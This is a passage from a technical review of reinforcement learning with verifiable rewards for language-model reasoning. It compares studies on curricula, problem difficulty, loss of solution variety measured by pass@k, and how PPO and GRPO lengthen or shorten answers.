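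They then trained the same model on a smooth mix of three to nine digits and on a gapped mix with only three, six and nine digits. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the smooth mix had four, six and ten digits, and the gapped mix had four, ten and eighteen. In the smooth mixes, success on each length rose sharply soon after success on the length below it, and the models had some success even on the longest. In the gapped mixes, success on the second length stalled for a long time, and success on the longest stayed at zero.

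The smaller model gives the fairer comparison, because nine digits was the maximum length in both of its mixes. Problems of that length made up a third of the mix with gaps but only a seventh of the smooth mix. Including the lengths in between helped more than extra practice on the hardest problems.

The experiments illustrate the theory more than they test it. By the theorem's definition, going from three digits to six is a moderate gap (R = 2), yet training stalled there. Part of the reason may be that long multiplication takes about N² single-digit products for N-digit numbers, so doubling the digits roughly quadruples the work. The theory also has no threshold at which a gap becomes too wide for a real model with a finite budget. It varies only problem length, whereas in practice a hard problem may need a skill that no easier problem teaches.

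Developers can sometimes build the missing steps themselves. The rewritten formats and partial solutions described in the previous section do this for single problems.

### Explicit curricula on school mathematics

Some evidence favours an explicit order. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* compares several schedules for training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. A static curriculum ranks the 7,473 training problems once, by how often the untrained model solves them in 32 attempts, and presents them from easiest to hardest. A staged curriculum trains only on problems whose current pass rate falls within a target range. The range starts at five to seven correct answers in eight attempts, then moves down one at a time, to four to six and eventually to one to three. It moves when accuracy on a separate set of problems stops improving.

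The table gives test accuracy in percent for three random seeds. The model scored 61.41% before training.

| Training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order by difficulty | 64.59 | 64.14 | 64.59 | 64.44 |
| Static, easy to hard | 65.35 | 64.97 | 65.35 | 65.22 |
| Medium problems only | 64.59 | 64.22 | 64.67 | 64.49 |
| Staged, to 2–4 passes of 8 | 65.58 | 65.35 | 66.79 | 65.91 |
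| Staged, 100 updates at 1–3 passes | 63.53 | 64.04 | 64.58 | 64.05 |

The staged curriculum beat the static one by 0.23, 0.38 and 1.44 points. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, that means 3, 5 and 19 more correct answers, so the first two leads are negligible. The staged runs also trained on fewer problems, because the researchers set 640 aside to decide when to change stages.

Comparing the static curriculum with unordered training tests the effect of order most directly, since both used the full training set. The static curriculum scored about 0.8 points higher and led with all three seeds, whereas Zhu and colleagues found the opposite effect. One possible reason is that GSM8K problems resemble one another, so the model forgets less when it moves on to harder ones. The choice of checkpoint may also explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues compared models at the end of training, while the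 static and unordered scores here are the best test results at any point in the run, so a curriculum that harmed the model late in training could still score well here.

The pass rates behind the static ranking also went out of date. After 5,500 steps, the next 500 problems had an average pass rate of 56%, up from 40% when the researchers ranked them. The overall order held up better than the individual ratings. Over a full run of ordinary GRPO, the problems' original and final ranks had a correlation of 0.81, although only 21% of the problems that started in the medium range were still there at the end. This may be why a rough order fixed in advance still worked.

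Moving the staged curriculum to problems with one to three passes lowered accuracy by 2.05, 1.31 and 2.21 points within 100 updates. The paper interprets this as a limit on useful difficulty, but the model may have trained for too long. With two of the three seeds, accuracy on the separate set had already dropped by 9 and 12 points as training continued on problems with two to four passes. A control run that stayed on those problems for the same 100 updates, with test accuracy measured, would have distinguished the two explanations.

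### Speed, accuracy or habits

In Huang and colleagues' theory, a better range of difficulties changes how soon the model masters the hardest problems. With a limited budget, a delay can look like an inability to learn, as it did for nine-digit multiplication. The experiments with explicit schedules report accuracy.

None of these papers measured whether the order of problems makes a model guess, give up or persist. The staged models of Zhu and colleagues do give indirect evidence of specializing, because they ended up better in whichever region they had trained on last.

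Because their scoring is strict, lucky answers can't explain uniform mixing's lead. But they don't compare how often each schedule produced a right answer with faulty steps, which a separate experiment suggests is worth checking. When the reward depended only on the final answer, abductive performance fell below its level before RLVR under both recipes they tried, and giving the written steps a weight of 20% restored it. One explanation is that the model had learned to reach answers without valid steps, and the strict scoring counts such answers as failures.

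The theory of the implicit curriculum largely excludes such habits because it assumes that a chain of wrong operations almost never leads to the right final state. Under that assumption, lucky successes add noise but don't reinforce any particular shortcut. The assumption fails for the geometry problem described earlier, which taught a model to give bare answers.

If models keep most of what they learn last, the end of a curriculum may affect their habits more than the beginning. An easy-to-hard schedule ends with the problems that models are most likely to pass by luck, while uniform mixing keeps training them on problems where sound reasoning is rewarded. This is a plausible but untested reason to avoid ending on very hard problems. An effect of order on answer length would also have been hard to detect in the GSM8K runs, because they included a small reward for staying between 60 and 650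 tokens. A direct test would train models in different orders to the same accuracy, then compare the length and soundness of their reasoning.

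## When easy problems crowd out hard ones

When the difficulty levels in a mix are well spaced, easy problems improve a model until it can start to solve harder ones. But easy problems can also interfere with learning the harder ones, because problems the model already solves keep producing updates that change the parameters it uses for everything else. Several studies find that this reduces the number of problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts, even while its accuracy in a single attempt rises.

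### Training on problems that are already solved

Chen and colleagues, whose 20-epoch run on MATH lost pass@256 while pass@1 barely moved, call the cause overtraining. An update on a problem counts as overtraining once that problem has nothing left to add to the chosen measure of success. For a problem with pass rate p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

The rate at which pass@1 rises with p, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is always 1. For pass@256, the rate is 256 at p = 0, about 20 at p = 0.01 and practically zero at p = 1/8. Improving on a problem that the model already solves once in eight attempts can therefore still add a lot to pass@1 but almost nothing to pass@256.

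Because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of p, the researchers averaged the rate above over all the pass rates that could have produced each result. Problems with no pass in eight attempts still accounted for 97% of the potential benefit to pass@256.

They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 7,500 MATH training problems. In each run, the model attempted each problem eight times as usual, but learned only from problems with a particular number of passes at that step (zero, one, four or eight). Each pass got a positive weight and each failure a negative one, regardless of the other attempts at the same problem, so that problems with zero or eight passes would still affect training.

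The model that learned only from problems with zero passes had a higher pass@256 on difficult benchmarks than the original model. Learning from problems with more passes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of passes.

The successful run only made failed attempts less likely and never reinforced a correct answer. This left more probability for approaches the model had rarely tried, which are not necessarily better. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* that when the correct answer is improbable, lowering the probability of one wrong answer mostly raises that of other answers the model already rates as likely, whether right or wrong.

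Because eight attempts often miss a solvable problem, the run also trained on some problems that the model could already solve occasionally.

### Preventing losses or adding gains

Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). It gives problems with zero passes a relative weight of about 67%, those with one pass about 23%, those with two about 7%, and those with three about 2%. Problems with four or more passes get no weight. The table compares BBG with a baseline that trains on all problems. Both methods give passes less weight than failures. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256.

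| Benchmark | Before training | Baseline, 20 epochs | Baseline, 5 epochs | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG's pass@1 was as much as 1.8 points below the baseline's, but BBG avoided the baseline's loss of pass@256. There is little evidence that it expanded the range of problems the model could solve. Its lead over the original model is at most 0.4 points on three of the benchmarks, and its ten-point lead on AIME amounts to three problems out of 30. Each method had only one training run, and the paper gives the baseline's pass@256 on OlympiadBench as 74.6 in one place and 73.7 in another. Simply stopping training after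 five epochs also avoided much of the loss.

The researchers also tracked individual problems through ordinary training. The original model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of 976 problems outside the training set. By the end of training, the model solved 38 of those 265 at least once, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 it had solved before.

Some of these changes are due to chance, but the losses are much better established than the gains. If a problem's pass rate stays the same and it is solved only once across two tests of 256 attempts each, that pass is equally likely to fall in either test. If it is solved five times, all five passes will fall in the later test only about 3% of the time. Only three of the 38 newly solved problems had five or more passes after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before training.

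*F-GRPO*, which showed how small groups miss rare correct methods, reduces the weight of a problem's update as its pass rate rises. This is milder than dropping the problem once its pass rate reaches a threshold.

### Interference between problems

Overtraining explains why updates on solved problems don't help pass@256, but not why they lower it. One possible reason is interference, where learning to solve one problem makes correct answers to another less likely. For a small training step, Nguyen and colleagues derive that

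change in the log probability of another answer ≈ η × K × A

Here η is the step size, A is the advantage of the answer the model is learning from, and K is the dot product of the two answers' gradients. If K is negative, reinforcing the first answer suppresses the second.

To look for this, Nguyen and colleagues trained models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they collected four of the original model's answers to each problem, and during training they tracked the probability of the correct ones. The updates increasingly lowered that probability. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose, but pass@256 fell below its starting level after about 300 steps. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the probability of correct answers went with larger drops in pass@128.

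This measure can't fully separate interference between problems from a loss of variety in the answers to each problem. If a model moves from one correct method to another, the probability of its old answers falls even though it still solves the problem. The correlation also doesn't show that one quantity causes the other to change, since both change during training.

A clearer example comes from the Qwen2.5-Math models. Before reinforcement learning, some of their answers work through a problem in program code and others in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, and the models moved towards it during training. Because they had specialized in the style that suited most of their training problems, they also used it more on the Minerva benchmark, where code had been more accurate.

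Nguyen and colleagues propose training only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong. They also penalize the model for giving low probability to the original model's answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO lowered pass@256 on Minerva from 66.9% to 60.7%, while their method raised it to 71.7% with a similar pass@1. Because the method changes both the problems and the penalty, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

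### Adding easy problems to a hard set

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding easy problems to training helps a model learn hard ones. The researchers collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. They trained the model on these hard problems alone, on the hard problems plus 256 easier ones, and on the hard problems plus about 1,000 easier ones. The model initially solved the problems in the set of 256 easier ones about 30% of the time.

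The same study introduces a method, also called POPE, that gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution to each hard problem. The table includes runs with and without this guidance. The hard problems in the table are the ones used in training, and the model received no guidance when tested on them. HMMT is a student competition that is usually harder than AIME.

| Training set | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
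|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLVR) | 0.57 | 7.42 | 48.13 | 29.06 |
| Hard | 13.55 | 32.89 | 49.58 | 31.04 |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.22 | 23.81 | 57.19 | 37.19 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.24 | 25.12 | 61.88 | 37.03 |
| Hard with guidance | 15.50 | 42.53 | 53.12 | 37.81 |
| Hard with guidance + 256 easy | 14.32 | 38.93 | 58.75 | 38.12 |
| Hard with guidance + 1,000 easy | 13.98 | 36.42 | 62.01 | 40.45 |

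Without guidance, adding easy problems reduced what the model learned from the hard ones, though it still improved on them. Training on the mix also raised the AIME score far more than training on hard problems alone, so a developer who cares mainly about problems of AIME's difficulty would prefer the mix.

Dilution may explain part of the slowdown. With 1,000 easy problems, the hard ones make up a fifth of the training set, so the model attempts them less often in the same number of steps. A smaller experiment suggests that dilution doesn't explain all of it. Qu and colleagues paired one hard problem with either a closely related easy problem or an unrelated one that the model solved equally often. The unrelated problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one.

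The paper is inconsistent about the effect of the related problem. According to the main text, it slightly sped up learning, but according to a figure caption, the model needed many more steps than with the hard problem alone. In both accounts, the related problem was less harmful than the unrelated one. Dilution can't explain that difference, since each took the same share of training.

Qu and colleagues attribute it to ray interference, an effect known from earlier reinforcement learning research, in which training concentrates on tasks that already earn rewards and progress on the others stalls. Huang and colleagues instead found an implicit curriculum, in which success on short problems led to success on longer ones. But their problems all exercised the same skill, and training still stalled for long periods when intermediate difficulties were missing. A mix of problems solved 30% of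 the time and problems almost never solved also lacks intermediate difficulties.

### Guidance from partial solutions

POPE gets past the lack of rewards on hard problems as follows:

1. Cut a human-written solution at several evenly spaced points.
2. Find the shortest opening from which the original model reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, use a random opening that covers less than a quarter of the solution.
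3. Give the model the problem and this opening, with an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from it.
4. Train on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the hard problems. The model learns only from text that it writes itself.

The guidance helped most when there were many easy problems. With 1,000 of them in the mix, it raised pass@1 on the hard problems from 2.2% to 14.0%, almost as high as the score from guided training without easy problems.

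Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a partial solution helps the model solve problems from scratch because it often goes back over the opening it was given, and so practises steps close to the start of the problem. To test this, they forbade the model to repeat or refer to the partial solution. It then did better on the guided problems but worse on the unguided ones, as their explanation predicts.

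Training the model to imitate the full human solutions was far less effective. The model's pass@1 on the hard problems was only 2.0%, and its AIME score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Both approaches need a written solution to every hard problem.

### Leaving out the easy problems

A simpler response is to train on hard problems alone. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* reports a test of this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The researchers first trained the model on all of MATH, sorted the problems by the trained model's accuracy on them, and discarded those it still never solved. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each difficulty band. Accuracy on the training problems rose clearly for the easier bands but hardly at all for the harder ones.

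The paper's explanation is primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. If so, RLVR would mostly improve accuracy on problems that suit the model's existing abilities. However, this result comes partly from how the researchers sorted the problems. They counted a problem as easy if the first run ended with high accuracy on it, so problems on which RLVR works well end up in the easy group.

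Hard-only training looks better when the model gets many attempts. The table gives pass@128 after 512 training steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLVR) | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 |
| All | 67.87 | 48.83 | 93.24 |
| Easy | 66.38 | 49.18 | 92.47 |
| Hard | 69.87 | 52.98 | 94.51 |

Training on hard problems beat training on the full set on every benchmark, but it is doubtful that it made the model able to solve more problems than before. Compared with the original model, the model trained on hard problems solved about seven more problems on OlympiadBench and one more on MATH-500, and its Minerva score fell. In a repeat with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, hard-only training again beat the full set, by 57.8% to 50.4% on OlympiadBench, but the original model had scored 61.0%. The safer conclusion is that training on hard problems narrows the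 range of problems a model can solve less than training on easy ones does.

When the researchers extended the Qwen run on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 declined, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell as the model gradually lost its ability to solve easy problems. But pass@128 kept rising on problems that the original model had never solved. This progress wasn't visible in the average because the test sets also contained many problems that the original model could already solve.

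A small experiment with images of handwritten digits shows the same pattern under tighter control. The researchers first trained a network on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then used GRPO to train it mainly on the rare ones. Pass@k improved at first, then declined as the network got worse at the common digits. When they started GRPO from a network with random parameters, pass@k did not decline, which suggests earlier learning contributes to the decline.

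### Where the missing solutions go

A model that stops producing a solution may have lost the ability to carry it out, or it may still be able to but never start it. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) separated these possibilities using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, the solutions include 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every solution, so the researchers knew which ones a model never found.

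They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives, and sampled 320 attempts at each of 150 test puzzles. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. The share of all valid solutions that the model found dropped from 33.7% to 11.1%. A separate model trained with GRPO showed the same pattern. Even on 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both steps, the share of solutions it found halved.

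Zhou and Li then measured how the probability of valid solutions had changed since step 25. The probability of each token had fallen by an average factor of about 90 before the first arithmetic operation, but only 1.3 after it. The change was concentrated in the choice of the first number and operator.

Between steps 50 and 275, the model became less likely to start certain solutions but better at completing them once started. At step 275, it completed a solution with a specified opening in 1.8% of attempts without help, and in 21.2% when the researchers supplied the first number and operator, such as "4 ×". The same help at step 50 gave only 11.3%. By step 275, the model could even complete openings that it had used at step 50 but no longer chose in any of 320 attempts.

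Since the ability remains, some of the variety can be recovered. Asking the model for a different method barely helped, but blending some of its later layers with their versions from step 50 raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering pass@1.

The narrowing also appears on ordinary mathematics. In one GSM8K problem, Henry meant to bake twice as many cookies as last year, but he baked 15 more than that, dropped five and has 110 left. The task is to find how many he baked last year. The original Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct answers. A version trained with RLVR never did so in 64 attempts and usually set up an equation instead.

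Both models solve that problem, so a model can lose a method and still be able to solve the problem. Across six mathematics benchmarks, RLVR reduced the variety of the Qwen model's first calculations by 30%, but pass@64 stayed almost the same (75.4% before and 76.0% after). In OLMo-3, an open model that went through two other training stages before RLVR, pass@1 rose with little loss of variety. Narrowing is therefore not inevitable, but OLMo-3 differs from the Qwen model in too many ways to tell what prevented it. Zhou and Li's main experiments didn't vary the difficulty of the training problems, so they show where variety is lost but not whether easy problems caused the loss.

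### Why hard-only training looks good in some studies and bad in others

The study of separate difficulty levels found that training only on problems a model had failed eight times could lower its accuracy. This is easier to reconcile with the results above because the study counted only single attempts, and single-attempt accuracy can fall while pass@128 rises. For example, if a model's pass rate falls from 90% to 80% on nine problems and rises from 0% to 2% on a tenth, its average pass@1 drops from 81% to 72%, but its pass@128 rises from 90% to 99%. Similarly, the long hard-only run in the primacy study lost accuracy on MATH-500 but improved on problems that the original model had never solved.

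Longer training can itself lower pass@k. In the primacy study, the same model on the same hard problems had a lower pass@128 after 2,048 steps than after 512. Chen and colleagues likewise found that most of the loss in pass@256 occurred in the later epochs of a single run. Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same training set depending on how long they train.

These studies also define "hard" differently. In the difficulty study, a problem is hard if the model failed it eight times before training, and in POPE, if the model failed it 128 times. In the primacy study, hard problems are those with low but nonzero accuracy after a full training run. Chen and colleagues select problems with no passes at the current step, so their set keeps changing.

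More importantly, the successful run learned only from failures, so it couldn't reinforce a lucky guess the way ordinary GRPO can. Its success therefore doesn't show that ordinary GRPO is safe on hard problems.

These studies don't separate the effect of model size from the effect of how "hard" is defined. POPE used the strictest definition, yet hard-only training slightly raised AIME accuracy, from 48.1% to 49.6%. Its 4-billion-parameter model was already strong at reasoning and could write up to 16,000 tokens per attempt in training. The difficulty study's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was much weaker, and hard-only training lowered its average. Size alone therefore can't explain the difference, but the model's starting ability, the token limit or the choice of problems could.

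## Which problems make a model reason longer or shorter

A token limit can make a solvable problem look impossible, so a model's progress depends partly on how long its answers are. RLVR often makes them longer. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning without first training it to imitate good answers, and its answers kept getting longer during training. Many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

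Long answers have at least three possible causes:

- Hard problems may need more steps, so a model that learns to solve them has to write more.
- The training algorithm may favour length in failed attempts, whether or not the extra text helps.
- Filtering may remove the easy problems, which reward short answers, and leave mostly problems that reward long ones.

### Easy problems as a check on length

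Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, attribute long reasoning to how training problems are filtered. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which already wrote very long reasoning, with 16 rollouts per problem and a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. They removed the problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts but kept the ones it never solved, because some of those became solvable with a limit of 42,000 tokens. They chose a mix with a high proportion of moderately easy problems, though they don't state the exact shares.

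This first stage lasted 1,050 steps. A second stage of 255 steps kept the same token limit and used 14,500 harder problems, ordered from easy to hard. The table shows accuracy in percent, then average answer length in tokens. The token limit during testing was 42,000. Omni-MATH-Hard contains olympiad problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, GSM-Plus has altered grade-school math problems, and IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

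| Benchmark | Before training | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3 / 21,090 | 60.0 / 10,604 | 70.0 / 9,368 |
| Omni-MATH-Hard | 4.6 / 29,642 | 35.8 / 12,380 | 47.4 / 11,612 |
| MATH-500 | 97.6 / 5,466 | 95.0 / 3,575 | 95.2 / 3,162 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.2 / 8,882 | 63.6 / 6,926 | 70.2 / 6,290 |
| GSM-Plus | 89.1 / 1,792 | 89.2 / 2,124 | 89.0 / 1,893 |
| IFEval | 38.6 / 2,074 | 39.9 / 2,013 | 39.5 / 1,950 |

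After both stages, answers to AIME problems were less than half as long, and the model solved one fewer of the 30 problems. After the first stage alone, which emphasized easy problems, it solved four fewer. Average accuracy over the six benchmarks rose by 6.8 points, but without Omni-MATH-Hard it fell by 0.4 points. The original model's score of 4.6% on Omni-MATH-Hard is suspiciously low, since a 3-billion-parameter model that was far worse at AIME scored 35%. Many of the original model's answers probably never finished, or the grader couldn't read them.

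The token limit may explain much of the shortening. At the start of training, more than 15% of answers hit the limit and so earned nothing. On AIME 2025, the untrained model scored 73% when allowed 42,000 tokens but only about 33% when allowed 16,000. Such a model can earn far more reward just by finishing within the limit, whatever the mix of problems.

A control run with the same limit and a harder mix would separate the two effects, but the study doesn't include one. The closest substitutes are runs in *Implicit Compression Regularization* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) that used ordinary GRPO on DAPO's competition problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens and no extra weight on easy problems. Qwen3-4B's answers on AIME 2025 shrank from 12,759 tokens to 9,087, and accuracy rose slightly, from 49.5% to 50.5%. But the answers of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model hardly changed in length,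 so a limit doesn't always shorten answers.

During the first stage, the model's answers to GSM-Plus problems, which are easy, grew by 19%, while its answers to AIME problems halved. This also fits the token-limit explanation. If easy problems had taught the model to be brief, its answers to them should have become shorter.

Bounhar and colleagues argue that easy problems dominate training because they supply most of the reward. But by the multiplier given earlier, a problem solved in 15 of 16 attempts counts about half as much as one solved in eight. Easy problems can therefore shape answer length only if there are many of them and their shorter rollouts pass more often, or get more weight, than their longer ones.

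### Why failure lengthens answers under PPO

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, attribute changes in reasoning length to the training algorithm. Their main argument concerns Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from any point in an answer. PPO computes each token's advantage from the difference between the outcome and those predictions, whereas GRPO compares rollouts within a group. Under PPO, a problem that the model never solves can therefore still change the model.

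The argument has four steps:

1. The reward r arrives only at the last token. Let R be the difference between r and the value model's prediction just before the end.
2. PPO passes R back to earlier tokens and multiplies it by a factor λ, usually 0.95, for each token it goes back. If the predictions barely change from one token to the next, the token j places before the end gets an advantage of about λʲR.
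3. Over a long answer, these advantages add up to about R/(1 − λ), which is 20R when λ is 0.95.
4. PPO implementations commonly average over the answer's T tokens. The loss, which the optimizer tries to reduce, is the negative of this average:

loss ≈ −R / (T × (1 − λ))

For a failure with R = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 if the answer has 1,000 tokens and 0.001 if it has 10,000. For a success with R = 1, the loss is −0.02 at 1,000 tokens and −0.002 at 10,000. A lower loss is better, so the formula favours longer answers among failures and shorter ones among successes.

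The optimizer affects length indirectly, by changing the probability of the stop token that ends an answer. Because this token comes last, it gets the largest share of the credit or blame for the result. The model becomes less likely to stop at that point after a failure and more likely after a success.

To test this, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every attempt earned a reward of −0.5. Its answers grew longer as the loss fell. That correlation is weak evidence, because the loss formula divides by length, so longer answers would lower the loss whatever caused them. The growth in length is more informative, because no attempt passed and so the model can't have learned that long answers succeed.

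However, the effect should fade. Once the value model correctly predicts −0.5 for these problems, R is zero and so is the push towards longer responses. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that R always has the same sign as the reward.

Fatemi and colleagues then trained the same model on three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, with average pass rates of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.16. On all three sets, and with both PPO and GRPO, responses became shorter as accuracy rose. Training on even fairly hard problems can therefore shorten responses if the model sometimes solves them. But with only four problems per set, the model might have memorized the answers and no longer needed to work them out.

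In a further experiment, two models gave much shorter answers after PPO training on eight of the hardest MATH problems, even to problems outside the training set, which makes memorization a less likely explanation. The table again shows accuracy in percent, then tokens. MMLU-STEM is a set of multiple-choice science and engineering questions.

| Benchmark | 1.5B, before | 1.5B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
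|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 / 4,842 | 81.0 / 1,965 | 92.9 / 3,718 | 90.3 / 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 / 12,104 | 30.0 / 6,752 | 53.3 / 10,510 | 51.7 / 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 / 7,847 | 69.4 / 2,936 | 89.4 / 5,674 | 88.1 / 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 / 2,597 | 53.1 / 821 | 50.7 / 1,093 | 58.1 / 701 |

The averages support Fatemi and colleagues' description of accuracy as preserved, but only because gains on MMLU-STEM offset drops of one to three points on every mathematics benchmark. They also picked checkpoints for short answers with reasonable accuracy, which favours the method. They recommend training first on hard problems, to build ability, and then on a few problems the model sometimes solves, to make its answers concise.

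### The length bias in GRPO

GRPO has a similar bias. The original version averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this divides each answer's advantage by its length. Take two correct answers with an advantage of +1, one of 500 tokens and one of 2,000. Each token gets a weight of 0.002 in the short answer and 0.0005 in the long one. For two wrong answers of the same lengths with an advantage of −1, the weights are −0.002 and −0.0005. GRPO therefore favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

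The effect of the length bias depends on how hard the problem is. When only one of eight rollouts passes, the bias favours the longest of the seven failures, but when seven pass, it favours the shortest of those passes. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore predicts that answers will get shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low.

Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, also doesn't divide by the answer's length. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so following the gradient of the expected reward means giving every token the full advantage, regardless of the answer's length. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the correction stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer, without reducing accuracy.

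Dividing by length gives each token in a long failure a weaker push. Fatemi and colleagues object, correctly, that the answer's total weight is unchanged because a longer answer has more tokens to add up. Their PPO formula relies on the same division, which Liu and colleagues found in several popular PPO programs, though it isn't part of PPO's stated objective. Without the division, the loss in the formula would be −R/(1 − λ), which doesn't depend on length, and only the effect on the stop token would remain.

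Papers disagree on how much the bias matters in GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* considers it minor, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance in each step. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small Qwen model trained with GRPO's averaging wrote much longer wrong answers than correct ones. The bias would produce this gap, but it could have other causes. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested the role of wrong answers more directly, using a simpler training method, and found that learning from both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than learning from correct ones alone.

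None of this applies to problems that the model never solves, since their advantages are all zero. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on four olympiad problems it never solved, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest this happened because short answers incur a smaller KL penalty. That explanation is puzzling, because the penalty is smallest when the model hasn't changed at all. In the earlier experiment with 190 always- or never-solved problems, the penalty kept the model near its starting point. The shortening may come from how their program estimates the penalty.

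GRPO can also shorten answers when the problems provide a signal. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO cut a model's answers about audio recordings to almost nothing, because the model could earn the reward without writing out its reasoning. Training on the geometry problem likewise led a model to give bare answers.

### What filtering adds

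The evidence against filtering is less direct. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing training problems from MATH. Dynamic sampling and a method that predicts which problems are partly solved both led to longer answers than random selection. With a 7-billion-parameter model, removing easy problems led to a sharp increase in answer length late in training. But the study measured length on the problems selected for training, which were harder than a random sample, so a model would write more on them even if its habits hadn't changed.

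In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by following a fixed set of problems that the model solved in every rollout at the start of training, so the problems gave no signal under GRPO. The model's answers to them still grew longer during training, as did its answers on a separate test set. Words such as "however" and "wait", which often introduce a check or a new attempt, became more frequent on both easy and hard problems.

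The extra length must have come from training on other problems. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learned habits on hard problems that it also applied to easy ones, where they don't help. This supports part of the argument against filtering, that training on harder problems can make a model wordy on all problems. It doesn't show that keeping easy problems would prevent this, because a problem solved in every rollout gives the model no signal to shorten its responses.

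Wu and colleagues found a way to discourage unusually long reasoning on problems where every rollout passes. If all 32 rollouts on a problem pass, their method cuts off any that run more than three standard deviations past the group's average length, at that threshold. A shortened rollout usually loses its final answer and fails. If only one of the 32 fails, it gets an advantage of −5.57, while each of the others gets +0.18. The method needs large groups, since in a group of eight no rollout can be three standard deviations above the average.

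The cutting affected only about 0.5% of rollouts. Still, with an 8,000-token limit in training, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on AIME 2024 fell from 13,088 tokens to 4,903, and accuracy rose from 55.1% to 62.6%. A version trained with DAPO on the same problem collection used 9,983 tokens and scored 57.6%. The full method includes two other changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cutting, but it suggests that easy problems can limit answer length under a suitable training procedure.

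### When extra length helps

Some of the extra length improves accuracy. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that accuracy on hard mathematics benchmarks kept rising as they allowed two Qwen models more tokens. In their tests, a reward that directly penalizes long answers cut Qwen3-4B's average answer from 5,689 tokens under ordinary GRPO to 2,993, but accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 69.5% to 60.3%.

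Whether longer reasoning helps depends on the problem. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared answers of different lengths to the same question, before any further training. Length made little difference on questions that the model nearly always or almost never solved. On questions it solved some of the time, accuracy was highest for answers about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and fell for much shorter or longer answers. This fits the idea that hard problems need more steps, but only up to a point.

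Response length is a poor measure of how much a model checks its work or starts over. Liu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "Aha!" in answers from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek later trained with reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but answers with more reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. Training on problems the model never solves can also produce longer answers that are mostly filler.

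### Patching a failing attempt

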